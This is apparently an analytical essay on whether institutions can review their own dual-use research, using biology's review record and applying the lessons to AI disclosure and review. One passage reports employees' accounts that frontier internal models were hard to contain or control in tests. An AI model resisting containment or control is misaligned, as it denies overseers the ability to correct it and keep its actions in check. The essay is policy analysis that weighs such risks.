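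In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the two companies announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the flaws had always existed, didn't affect the new post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had reported the flaws to the government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also promised to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. The companies didn't announce a pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

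Reports still conflict about the NSA's role. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported on 6 December that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency was disputing accounts of such a request.

### Who found the weaknesses and who decided

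This is the best example so far of early detection in AI. The companies tested their models before release, found the flaws and told the government while users still had time to switch to safer methods. They did so without outside prompting, whereas in the drug-discovery case Spiez Laboratory had to suggest the search. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, though. They haven't published when they found the flaws, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported them. Outsiders also can't know about any weaknesses the companies missed.

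The companies also issued the warning without revealing the method. Banks and software makers can replace old encryption without knowing how the attack works, so withholding the details does relatively little harm to defenders. This approach works only when a remedy already exists. If a model had found a similar flaw in the new standards, a warning would have alarmed everyone while leaving them no safe alternative to adopt. Even with a remedy available, independent cryptographers couldn't check the companies' reassurances because the details were secret.

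As with GPT-2, secrecy lasts only until somebody else makes the same discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic reached their results separately, and VandeHei reports that Google had made similar progress to a lesser extent. The companies use this point to argue for continuing the research. It is a strong reason to replace old encryption quickly, but a weaker reason to keep producing new attacks, because spies could steal every new result. According to VandeHei, US intelligence officials worried about such theft and feared that China could use stolen work to make its own progress.

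Anthropic made the decision about HAWK itself, after consulting others. For the more serious weaknesses, the companies and the government decided together in private what to tell the public. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he likens to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of this as proactive, but if his account is right, some release decisions that look like self-governance already involve a government veto. Outsiders can't tell which decisions those are, or what standard the officials apply.

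A standing procedure would make such decisions easier to check. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a coordinator inside the US government who would receive reports of dangerous capabilities from AI developers and independent researchers, then pass the important ones to agencies that can respond. Developers would prepare response plans in advance. In 2026 the companies seem to have done much of this informally. A coordinator could also keep a dated record of each report, so an auditor could later see how long a company had waited.

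### Keeping models inside the company

A company can release nothing and use a model only internally. Outsiders then can't misuse the model unless they steal it, but they also can't benefit from it or test it independently. The company's staff can still misuse the model, and it may behave dangerously while they use it.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could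 slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

Anthropic's reply is correct but incomplete. Keeping a model internal addresses misuse by customers, but it does little about a model that its own developers can't control. Without a release, the company also doesn't have to explain its safety tests to the public.

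In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

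These employees knew the companies' work firsthand, so their warnings deserve attention. Staff at a company about to sell shares also have a financial reason to keep quiet, which makes a public objection more credible. But their accounts don't show that any particular model is too dangerous to release, and outsiders can't examine the tests that alarmed them. Hubinger and Coxon worked at the same company and drew different conclusions about its behavior.

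On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. If many did, it would be harder for a company to claim that its own experts support its decisions. But the company would also have fewer people inclined to question a test result, and those who resigned would lose access to the unreleased models they were worried about.

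## What biology's record shows about institutions finding their own risky research

AI companies have screened their models for dangerous capabilities for only a few years, and outsiders can rarely check what they missed. Biology has a longer record, because local committees have reviewed risky experiments since the 1970s. Reviewers looking for research that someone could misuse have found very little of it, but it is hard to tell whether they missed it or there was little to find.

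### From Asilomar to the local committees

The biologists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 had no power to bind anyone. Their proposals gained force in June 1976, when NIH made them the core of its guidelines for the research it funded. Local biosafety committees still apply a revised version of those guidelines.

*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on historical precedents for governing AI, argues that the biologists' self-policing was "a small part of a much larger process", although people often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern risky research themselves. On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a special hearing on the new research that scientists at Harvard and MIT wanted to do in the city. A local review board then had to agree on rules that the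 city council would accept, or the city might ban the work completely.

The board met in public twice a week throughout the autumn, and scientists explained their plans to people outside the field. Residents asked for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements, and the council passed an ordinance in February 1977. Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley and other towns held similar debates, and none simply copied the NIH guidelines. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The stricter rules evidently didn't prevent this, though it might have happened under any rules because the city has two famous universities.

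All these rules dealt with accidents. Deliberate misuse became a policy question mainly after the anthrax letters of 2001. Earlier that year, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents had reported that adding a gene to the mousepox virus made it kill even vaccinated mice. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) describes how American science responded. Outside pressure again played a part. George Poste, who chaired a Pentagon task force on bioterrorism, was among those who warned scientists that if they didn't start discussing controls, others might impose draconian ones.

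In 2003, a report from the US National Academies recommended that existing biosafety committees also review seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making a vaccine ineffective or helping a pathogen spread. In 2007, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, proposed that principal investigators first decide whether their own projects were dual-use research of concern (DURC), and that institutions review only the projects the investigators identified. A 2014 federal policy required institutions to check government-funded work for 15 listed agents and seven kinds of experiment.

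### How rarely reviewers flagged anything

Rappert collected figures from journals and funders that had looked for research of concern.

| Who looked | What they looked at | What they flagged |
|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals | A sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted after the journals adopted new guidance in 2003 | 3 |
| Nature Publishing Group | 74,000 biology submissions, 2005–2008 | 28 |
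| Wellcome Trust, a British research charity | Grant applications, 2009 to early 2014 | 2 |
| NIH, outside institutions | 381 projects using high-consequence pathogens or toxins, early 2012 | 10 |
| NIH, its own laboratories | 404 projects using high-consequence pathogens or toxins, early 2012 | 0 |

Flagging research seldom made much difference. Nature's publisher rejected none of its 28 flagged papers over dual use, and the Wellcome Trust turned down both of its flagged applications on grounds of scientific merit. NSABB later reversed its advice to cut details from the bird flu papers, in one case by 12 votes to 6. As far as Rappert could tell, no formal civilian review since 2003 had ultimately found that a project's risks outweighed its benefits. Over the same period, the United States spent billions of dollars more on biodefence research, much of it on the kind of work most likely to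 cause concern.

The journal figures are the least surprising because most biology papers have nothing to do with dangerous pathogens. The NIH figures are more informative because all 785 projects used a dangerous agent, yet only 1.3% counted as DURC.

### Why so little turned up

The simplest explanation is that very little research is dangerous enough to qualify. Reviewers had flagged few projects by 2007, so NSABB predicted that year that few would count as DURC and that a principal investigator's first assessment shouldn't take long. That reasoning is partly circular, because a quick assessment by the person running the project will tend to keep the number flagged low.

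The NIH count also gives some reason to doubt that danger alone determined the result. If dangerous projects had been spread evenly across the 785 projects, the chance of all ten falling outside NIH's own laboratories would be less than one in a thousand. Either NIH's laboratories did quite different work from the others, or people judged their work differently.

Rappert concentrates on other explanations, including life scientists' low awareness of misuse. A system that relies on principal investigators to raise concerns can't work if those investigators have no concerns.

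But researchers may notice more risks than the official figures show. In a 2007 survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, nearly one in six said worries about bioterrorism had led them to change their research, for example by dropping a project or choosing different collaborators. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and people who worried about bioterrorism were probably more likely to respond. Even if the true figure was much lower, some scientists were dealing with risks privately, and their institutions may never have heard about them.

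In one case, a team that had found a new type of botulinum toxin, for which no effective treatment existed, consulted several federal agencies and then published its 2013 paper without the genetic sequence. It planned to withhold the sequence until someone developed an antitoxin. The people closest to the work detected the risk early, without depending on a committee to catch it.

The criteria may also be too narrow. Reviewers usually judge one experiment or manuscript at a time, but science builds up gradually, so someone can nearly always argue that earlier papers had already revealed the dangerous part. The mousepox scientists said that other work, before and after their 2001 paper, also showed how to make viruses more lethal. That other work attracted little attention. The researchers who reconstructed the 1918 flu virus in 2005 were finishing a long series of funded and published studies.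 A funder that reviewed whole lines of research could have asked years earlier whether it wanted that result.

The way reviewers weigh benefits against harms also helps to explain why they refused almost nothing, though it explains less about why they flagged so little in the first place. They tend to assume that research will bring benefits but ask for evidence that it will bring harm. To estimate the harm, they would need to know who might use the result, for what purpose and how soon, and they usually can't. NSABB's 2007 framework set out who should weigh the two but not how.

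These explanations lead to different predictions. If researchers lack awareness, training them or adding reviewers who know about security should increase the number of flagged projects. If the criteria are too narrow, re-examining the same projects under broader criteria should increase that number. If dangerous research really is rare, neither change should reveal much research that deserves concern. Germany's few recorded cases leave the same question open. Some newer evidence comes from the United States, where a 2024 survey asked about staffing and the government re-examined existing projects under a broader definition in 2025.

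### The 2024 survey of biosafety staff

For *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024), Gillum, Tran and colleagues sent a survey to 1,096 people, mostly members of a biosafety association or the contacts for local biosafety committees. They received 541 full or partial responses and analysed the 520 from the United States. The respondents were individuals, so a large university could appear several times. Many respondents skipped questions.

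Among survey respondents, 126 said their workplace did research covered by the federal DURC policy, 231 said it didn't and 50 didn't know. The 50 who didn't know are a little alarming, since they are among the people an institution would rely on to find such research.

The clearest result was that respondents from institutions with more biosafety or biosecurity specialists were more likely to report DURC. Only 14% of those from institutions with a single specialist did so, compared with 56% of those from institutions with five or more. Respondents from the largest teams were also more likely to say their institution reviewed experiments that the policy didn't cover (56%, compared with 20% from one-person teams).

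Bigger biosafety teams may find more dual-use research of concern (DURC), since a lone specialist who has to inspect laboratories, train staff and deal with paperwork may have no time to ask what a set of results could be used for. It may also be that institutions doing more dangerous work hire more specialists. A university that opens a high-security laboratory will report more DURC and employ more biosafety staff, even if those staff never find any of it themselves.

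The second explanation probably accounts for a good part of the link. The 2014 policy covered listed agents that the government already regulates, so an institution usually knows it has them and has to employ people to manage them. The finding about extra reviews fits the first explanation better, because reviewing experiments outside the policy is optional and takes staff time. But a university with a lot of dangerous research also has more reason to do those reviews. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare institutions with similar research and different numbers of staff, or follow the same institution before and after it hired more.

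Gillum and colleagues also report that larger teams were better at identifying potential problems with risky experiments. Their evidence is respondents' ratings of their own institution's system for reporting rule-breaking, such as a hotline. The average rating was 3.99 out of 5 in the largest teams and 3.32 in one-person teams. Specialists in larger teams may well run a better hotline, but they are also rating their own department. The paper's suggestion that four is the optimal team size has even weaker support. Four-person teams most often reviewed experiments beyond the policy (66%), but the gap between them and larger teams could easily be chance.

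Of the 295 staff in the survey who described how they divided their time, 205 spent at least three quarters of it on biosafety, which is mainly about accidents. Only 17 spent that much on biosecurity, which covers theft and misuse. Respondents at universities rated funding for DURC oversight at 2.13 out of 5 and for the Federal Select Agent Program at 2.87. The law requires the Select Agent Program, while the DURC policy was only a condition of federal funding.

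Respondents from at least 49 institutions said their workplace did research that might produce pathogens that scientists had made more contagious or more deadly and that could cause a pandemic. Only three institutions had ever submitted such work to the federal health department for the special review it was supposed to receive.

Gillum and colleagues suggest that the respondents may have understood the definition more broadly than the department did, that the work may have been exempt because it had no federal funding, or that the department may have been missing most of it. Private funding probably can't explain the whole gap, because only 23 of the 64 people who reported this research worked for private organisations. Different definitions could explain more of it, but that would still be a problem for self-governance, because the local specialists and the officials relying on them wouldn't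 have agreed on what they were looking for.

### How about 40 projects came to be suspended in 2025

On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", roughly work that makes a pathogen more harmful, for instance by helping it spread or resist treatment. The order used a broader definition than earlier policies, so NIH had to go back through research it had already approved.

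In a notice of 18 June, NIH (2025) required everyone with an award to review their ongoing work, including unfunded collaborations, and report by 30 June any project that met the definition and that NIH hadn't already identified. The University of Michigan (2025) gave its researchers one week. Those who thought their work might qualify had to fill in a self-assessment or contact the biosafety committee's staff for help deciding. As in NSABB's 2007 plan, the committee depended on researchers to raise the issue first.

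There appears to be no public count of how many projects researchers reported, so the part of the search most relevant to self-governance can't be assessed. The incentives to report were poor. NIH said it would accept no requests for exceptions once it judged that a project met the definition. A principal investigator who reported a borderline project therefore risked the salaries of everyone working on it, and had less than two weeks to decide.

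Officials were meanwhile searching NIH's own records. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement NIH later posted on X. NIH said the director's office had asked the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most of this work, for every project that might fall under the definition. NIAID's staff drew up a list, then "inappropriately" judged for themselves which projects were really dangerous and removed the rest. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause.

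Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, described the same decision as overruling the experts. It cited *The Washington Post* in saying that Memoli had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers considered safe. The two accounts are compatible, because the staff had used their judgement to shorten the list and Memoli thought the order gave them no authority to do so.

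In July 2025 NIH suspended about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among them. Memoli had also told the White House about another 172 awards that NIH might suspend.

### Whether the search found the right projects

Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so scientists don't generally expect it to start a dangerous new epidemic. Some of the other suspensions were harder to understand. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news site's version of a report in *Science*, says that some of the projects studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and didn't use pathogens directly. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, complained that NIH was ignoring the heavy scrutiny this research already received.

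Tuberculosis kills more people than any other single infectious agent, and an experiment that made it resist the remaining drugs would deserve careful review. NIH had flagged 12 of the tuberculosis projects under the part of the definition that covers resistance to treatment. But Treatment Action Group says that most of the suspended studies were looking for the genes behind existing resistance, and that some were trying to weaken the bacterium. The group has an obvious interest in defending tuberculosis research, but its point is a good one. If a definition mentions resistance, work meant to overcome resistance will be flagged too unless somebody reads the proposals.

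People who wanted tougher controls also disliked the list. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that almost none of the suspended projects involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a long-standing critic of this research, alleged that the officials responsible for virology had "simply nullified" the order by failing to report their projects. He said dozens of studies on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and should have been on the list.

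Ebright's claim about the officials' motives is only an allegation, but NIH's statement doesn't fully explain the missing virology. If Memoli restored everything the staff had removed, most of the virus projects either weren't on the original list or were among the 172 awards still under consideration. The staff may also have read the definition differently from Ebright.

Broader criteria led to more projects being flagged, which gives some support to the view that the old criteria had kept the numbers down. But the increase is poor evidence that the old criteria had missed much dangerous research, because about half the added projects involved a slow-spreading, treatable disease. Safe projects may also have been suspended, and dangerous ones missed, under the broader criteria. Estimating how often either mistake happened would require an independent review of a sample of projects, including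 some that nobody flagged.

The pause was supposed to be temporary, but when the government issued a permanent policy in July 2026, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects suspended until the agency had worked out its own procedures. A researcher who had done nothing wrong could therefore lose more than a year. Colleagues who watched this happen have learned that being on such a list can set their work back, which gives them a reason not to volunteer their next project.

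### A wider job for the local committees

In August 2026, NIH proposed giving local biosafety committees more to do. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar. Those guidelines cover engineered genetic material, while the draft would cover laboratory research with almost anything biological that might harm human health, including natural pathogens and toxins. It would divide oversight between the government, the institution and the investigator according to risk, and reduce administrative requirements for low-risk work.

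The draft is meant to strengthen the committees and make them more like the boards that protect human participants and laboratory animals. It would also apply to privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money, which would close one of the gaps that could explain the 2024 survey's results. It still wouldn't cover institutions with no NIH money, and NIH asked for ideas on how to encourage them to comply voluntarily. The public had until 19 October to comment, and the rules would take effect six months after NIH published a final version.

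More authority would help a committee that already knows about a risky project, but it would do less for one that has a single overworked specialist or whose researchers never mention their projects. The draft is also mainly about laboratory safety, so an AI project done only on computers would still fall outside the committees' remit.

### What carries over to AI

The human problems carry over most directly, because AI researchers also judge their own work, know little about attackers and lose out if a reviewer stops them. The tuberculosis suspensions suggest that an AI institution should be careful how it responds to a reported concern. A short review with a deadline, during which the team can continue the harmless parts of the project, would give researchers less reason to keep quiet than an automatic suspension would.

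AI institutions could also keep better records than biologists did. Rappert found only scattered figures on what reviewers had flagged and decided, which made it hard to learn from experience. NIH's 2012 count is useful because it includes the projects that reviewers cleared. A university or AI company could publish the same information every year without revealing what any project was about.

Physical materials helped biology's reviewers find risky research, and AI reviewers mostly lack that help. A virus has to be stored in a freezer somewhere, so a biosafety officer may come across the work during an inspection even if the principal investigator says nothing. AI projects leave traces too, mainly in computing bills, but a bill shows only how much computing a team used, and a team that adapts a published model may need very little. Biology's reviewers found little even with freezers to inspect,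 so AI reviewers who wait for researchers to come forward will probably miss a lot.

Reviewers of AI research have no list of agents to check projects against, so they have to start from possible outcomes. They are in much the same position as NIH in 2025, working with a broad definition that covers both people causing a problem and people studying it. A search for projects that "improve the ability to evade detection" would find people who write spam and people who build spam filters. The review will need people who can tell such projects apart by reading the proposals, and who have permission to do so.

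Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University quoted by Huxiu, points out that biologists can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. AI teams can't always predict the result of training a model either, but they have the advantage that tests before release can catch some of what they failed to foresee, without the risk of infecting anybody.

Because NIH funded these institutions, it could order all of them to search their laboratories with a single notice, and it could stop paying for the research they found. In the 2024 survey, 71% of respondents said their workplace received federal money. A funder could do something similar for AI research at universities, as Stanford's review does on a small scale, but it has no such leverage over companies that pay for their own models. The survey gives a slight reason to worry about relying on companies'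 goodwill. Only 27% of respondents at for-profit institutions said their workplace reviewed experiments beyond those the policy covered, compared with 46% at public ones, though just 44 people from for-profit institutions answered.

How much a missed project matters depends most on how quickly others can copy it. In the 1970s, biologists paused their experiments while they worked out the rules, and Cambridge then took about eight months to settle its own. In 2019, two students matched the full version of GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced it. A search like the one in 2025 can still reduce the risk from a virus years after the project began, because officials can stop the funding and the laboratory can destroy its samples. If a university learns that an AI model is dangerous a year after publishing it, it has no comparable way to undo the release.

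## Whether institutional review can grow with the field

Supporters of self-governance argue that review can grow with research because every new laboratory brings in people who could review its projects. For that to work, institutions need enough reviewers for the number of projects. Institutions also have to reach similar decisions about similar projects, or the public's safety will depend on where a researcher works. And review has to cover every place where people do the research, because a single laboratory can release a dangerous result to everyone.

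### How much work the reviewers would have

Suppose the institutions in a field run 10,000 projects a year, of which 10 are dangerous. Their reviewers recognise 80% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flag 5% of the others. They would find 8 dangerous projects, miss 2 and raise about 500 false alarms, so only about one flagged project in 63 would be dangerous.

These numbers are invented, but whenever dangerous projects are rare, even fairly accurate reviewers spend most of their time on harmless ones. If each flagged project took ten hours of expert time, reviews would take about 5,000 hours a year, or roughly three full-time jobs. A field with 10,000 projects could afford that. The delay to 500 harmless projects may be a bigger problem, and reviewers who clear dozens of projects for every dangerous one may start approving projects out of habit.

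Reviewers could reduce false alarms by flagging only the clearest cases, but they would miss more dangerous projects. With about 10,000 harmless projects and 10 dangerous ones, if they flagged only 1% of the harmless projects and 50% of the dangerous ones, they would raise about 100 false alarms and miss 5 dangerous projects instead of 2. The reduction in false alarms would not justify the extra misses if a missed project could start an epidemic, but it might if the project could only help people send spam.

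Nobody knows how common dangerous AI projects are, and the workload depends heavily on it. If 100 of the 10,000 projects were dangerous, the original reviewers would find 80 of them, and about one in seven of the projects they flagged would be dangerous.

Growth alone doesn't make any of this worse, because if the field doubles in size, the number of people who could review flagged projects doubles along with the number of projects. The supporters' claim holds as long as each new researcher adds about as much reviewing capacity as work to review. But a new laboratory may bring experts in its own methods and nobody who knows about misuse. In the 2024 survey of American biosafety staff, people at institutions with only one specialist were much less likely to report reviews beyond those the rules required.

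### Sorting projects before experts read them

Institutions can save expert time through triage, a quick first check that picks out the projects worth reading closely. Suppose the roughly 500 flagged projects in the example go to specialists who recognise 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. They would confirm about 7 of the 8 dangerous projects and reduce the false alarms from 500 to 25. This assumes they don't tend to make the same mistakes as the first reviewers.

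*Dual-Use Quickscan* (Vennis, Schaap and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that the Netherlands Biosecurity Office built for the first check. A researcher who works with microorganisms answers 15 questions with "yes", "no" or "unknown". The questions include whether the work is likely to make a pathogen spread more easily and whether other people could use the resulting knowledge maliciously. Anyone who answers "yes" or "unknown" to any question should talk to the institution's biorisk adviser. If every answer is "no", dual-use potential is unlikely, but the tool's designers warn that the researcher can't rule it out. They recommend repeating the scan as the project changes.

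The tool costs an institution almost nothing, but small errors add up over 15 questions. If researchers with harmless projects wrongly answered "yes" to each question 5% of the time, independently, 54% of those projects would go to an adviser. An error rate of 1% would send 14%. The tool also can't catch a danger that the researcher doesn't recognise. The Biosecurity Office doesn't collect the answers, which protects sensitive information, but the office therefore can't compare the answers with what later happened.

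Software could do some of the sorting. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 biology preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review) for words connected with dangerous agents and techniques, and kept 2,361, or 4.5%. An AI model, GPT-4.1, then scored the most recent 1,000 of these from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work altered the range of hosts a pathogen can infect. The model scored each paper three times, and the researchers flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on at least one criterion.

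If the same proportion held for all 2,361 papers, the software would flag about 550, or 1% of the original collection. Experts could probably read that many. But the researchers had no large set of human judgements to compare with the scores, so nobody knows how many of the flagged papers deserved concern or how many dangerous papers the keyword search had excluded.

The model's ratings also varied between runs. Sharma and colleagues measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 before they rely on a set of ratings. The model's results ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, and it was least consistent about whether a paper described routes for synthesising something dangerous. Newer models may do better, but for now the results support the paper's modest proposal that biosafety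 committees use such software to choose what experts read first, while the experts still make the decisions.

A keyword search would be harder to design for AI research, which has no equivalent of a pathogen's name to search for.

Small institutions can also share a committee, as many do in Germany. A shared committee can afford a specialist in misuse and sees more cases, so its members get more practice. But it knows less about each laboratory, and a committee that serves twenty universities is less likely to hear from a worried student. It also starts to have the same distance from the work that supporters of self-governance criticize in outside regulators.

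### Research done by AI systems

The supporters' claim assumes that new research comes with new researchers. AI systems weaken that assumption because they can add projects without adding anyone to review them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes systems that generate ideas, search the literature, write and run code, analyse the results and draft reports. Others select and carry out physical experiments in automated laboratories. King expects that thousands of AI scientists could eventually work together on a single problem.

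Suppose such systems increase the number of projects from 10,000 to 100,000, and the same share of them are dangerous. Reviewers who are as accurate as before would find 80 dangerous projects, miss 20 and raise about 5,000 false alarms. The same number of people would have to do ten times as much reviewing, and even if they managed it, ten times as many dangerous projects would get through.

AI could also do some of the reviewing, and it would need to if the number of projects grew that fast. A model reviewing research by another copy of itself may overlook the same danger the first copy did. An institution could reduce this risk by using a different model for review and having people check a random sample of the projects that model cleared.

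A committee could also review a whole research programme instead of every experiment. For example, it might let an AI system search for new antibiotics on condition that a person approves any work on toxins before the system starts it. King argues that AI scientists must keep a complete record of how they reached each result. A reviewer could use that record to check whether the system had met the condition, which is often impossible with a human team that keeps patchy notes. But an institution can review only the systems it knows about, and a student may be running one on a personal account.

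### When 18 experts judged the same projects

Even with enough reviewers, institutions might make very different decisions about the same research. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) tested how much individual reviewers agree. They recruited 18 people with experience of reviewing biological risks and 49 students who had recently taken part in iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. Between July and November 2021, the participants assessed up to four real projects from past competitions.

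| Project | Intended benefit | Possible misuse | Experts who would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects that carry protective viruses to crops | Prevent bacterial infections in crops | Spreading harmful viruses the same way | 2 of 8 |
| Proteins built with amino acids outside the standard set | A wider range of proteins | New toxins, or DNA orders that evade screening | None |
| A fungus that evades cockroaches' immune defences | Pest control | Making other pathogens more lethal | None |
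| Bacteria that produce psilocybin, a psychedelic drug | Cheaper research into mental illness | Illegal drug production | 1 of 8 |

Each participant read a description of four to eight pages and answered questions adapted from the US government's guide for reviewing dual-use research of concern (DURC). They then rated the project's risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five levels. The researchers had expected experts to agree more than students did, because experts share a body of knowledge, but they found no evidence of this.

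The experts disagreed even more about the field as a whole. Their estimates of how much current synthetic biology research could be DURC ranged from 3% to 100%, with an average of 46%, close to the students' 48%. A committee run by someone at the low end of that range will work very differently from one run by someone at the high end.

The experts also considered eight possible remedies, such as more training, closer monitoring, changing the experiment or stopping it altogether. Two experts chosen at random agreed on about 60% of them. They agreed 81% of the time on whether to change or stop a project, because few experts wanted to do either. On the six milder remedies they agreed only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had decided by tossing coins.

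Agreement wouldn't guarantee a correct answer either. The competition's organisers regard the cockroach project as a near miss and tightened their rules after it. Yet participants rated it, on average, the least risky of the four projects, and none of the experts wanted to stop it.

The students rated each project before and after answering the detailed questions, and on average their ratings did not change. A longer form may therefore not improve a reviewer's judgement, although Stanford's experience suggests that writing a statement can help researchers notice risks in their own work. The students' excitement about a project also had no clear relation to how risky they thought it was. That is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that enthusiasm biases reviewers, but the students did not stand to gain from the projects, as a university does when it reviews its own research.

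### How far the disagreement would carry over to real committees

Eighteen experts are a small sample, and only 8 to 11 of them assessed each project. The figures for stopping a project therefore depend on one or two people. All the experts came from the United States, Canada or Europe.

The study probably overstates the disagreement between real committees. Its participants worked alone, whereas committee members can correct one another's mistakes and ask the researchers for missing information. Greene and colleagues also chose projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous, and reviewers would presumably agree more about clearer cases. But committees matter most in borderline cases, so disagreement there is still a problem.

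Discussion can't introduce a view that nobody on the committee holds. In this sample, a quarter of experts would stop the insect project. If that share holds among experts generally, a randomly chosen committee of five, the minimum under US policy, has a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of including none who would stop it. For the psilocybin project, which an eighth would stop, the chance is 51% (0.875⁵). A committee that begins in agreement also tends to become more certain as its members talk.

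The data are from 2021 and concern biology, so they don't directly measure how well AI reviewers would agree. AI reviewers might find some parts of the work easier, since they can often test a finished model and look at the same scores. They would still have to decide what a score means for an attacker, and they have had less time than biologists to develop shared standards.

### Making decisions more alike

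Greene and colleagues suggest giving every reviewer the same background information, including how often similar projects succeed, what the remedies cost, and roughly how many people have the skills to misuse the result. Some disagreements may come from unclear instructions. The students rated the psilocybin project much riskier than the experts did, perhaps because the two groups differed on whether making illegal drugs counts as dual use, which a sentence on the form could clarify.

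They also recommend asking reviewers to write down exactly what harm they fear and how it would happen, because two reviewers who both give a project a 4 may be worried about different things. Committee members should form their opinions privately and share them before any discussion, so that a confident or senior colleague doesn't sway them. These changes are cheap, and a university could make them on its own.

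Where experts already agree, institutions could adopt a rule and stop debating the question. For example, more than 80% of the recommendations on the psilocybin project called for better security, so tighter security could become the default for any project involving psychoactive drugs.

People with the same information may disagree because they tolerate different amounts of risk. Greene and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets a level of risk so low that practically everyone would accept it, then requires whatever precautions a power plant needs to stay below it. They concede that this would be much harder for dual-use research, because a pump failure is far easier to model than a future attacker's plans.

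Reviewers' disagreements about risk matter less when precautions are easy to adopt. If controlled access to a dataset takes an afternoon to set up, a committee can require it without deciding whether to rate the risk a 2 or a 4.

The paper also suggests that less experienced reviewers could do triage, though it warns against dismissing experts without more research. The students rated projects about 0.6 points riskier than the experts did and recommended more remedies. Extra caution would be tolerable in a first check, because an expert would then review the flagged projects. But the study doesn't show whether students would catch the dangerous projects, since nobody knows which of the four deserved the most concern.

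### How one lenient institution can undo the caution of the rest

Inconsistent decisions are especially dangerous when many institutions could carry out the same project. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why. Suppose several institutions independently consider a project that would do more harm than good. Each estimates the project's value with some error and goes ahead only if its estimate is positive. The project happens if just one institution is too optimistic, however sensible the others are.

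If each institution wrongly approves the project with probability p, it refuses with probability 1 − p. All N institutions refuse with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one approves is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each institution independently has a 2% chance of wrongly approving a project that should be refused, the chance that at least one of 10 institutions approves it is 18%. That chance passes 50% at 35 institutions and reaches 87% at 100. To bring it down to 18% with 100 institutions, each would have to cut its error rate from 2% to 0.2%.

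In this model, the institutions are all careful and want the best for everyone, and they are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Real institutions also gain money and prestige from their projects, which probably makes p higher.

The unilateralist's curse applies only to projects that many institutions can carry out. Few companies can afford to train the largest AI models, but thousands of groups can adapt a published one. The number of institutions able to carry out a project also tends to grow as computing gets cheaper. With GPT-2, for example, several groups held back similar models before two students released theirs, though the model may have been fairly harmless.

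Further refusals achieve little once a model is available to everyone. Adding institutions can therefore make the field less safe, even if each new one reviews its projects as carefully as the existing ones do.

### If institutions share their mistakes or talk to one another

The formula assumes that each institution's errors are independent, but committees read the same papers and may use the same guidance. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, notes that the people making such decisions are likely to have overlapping information.

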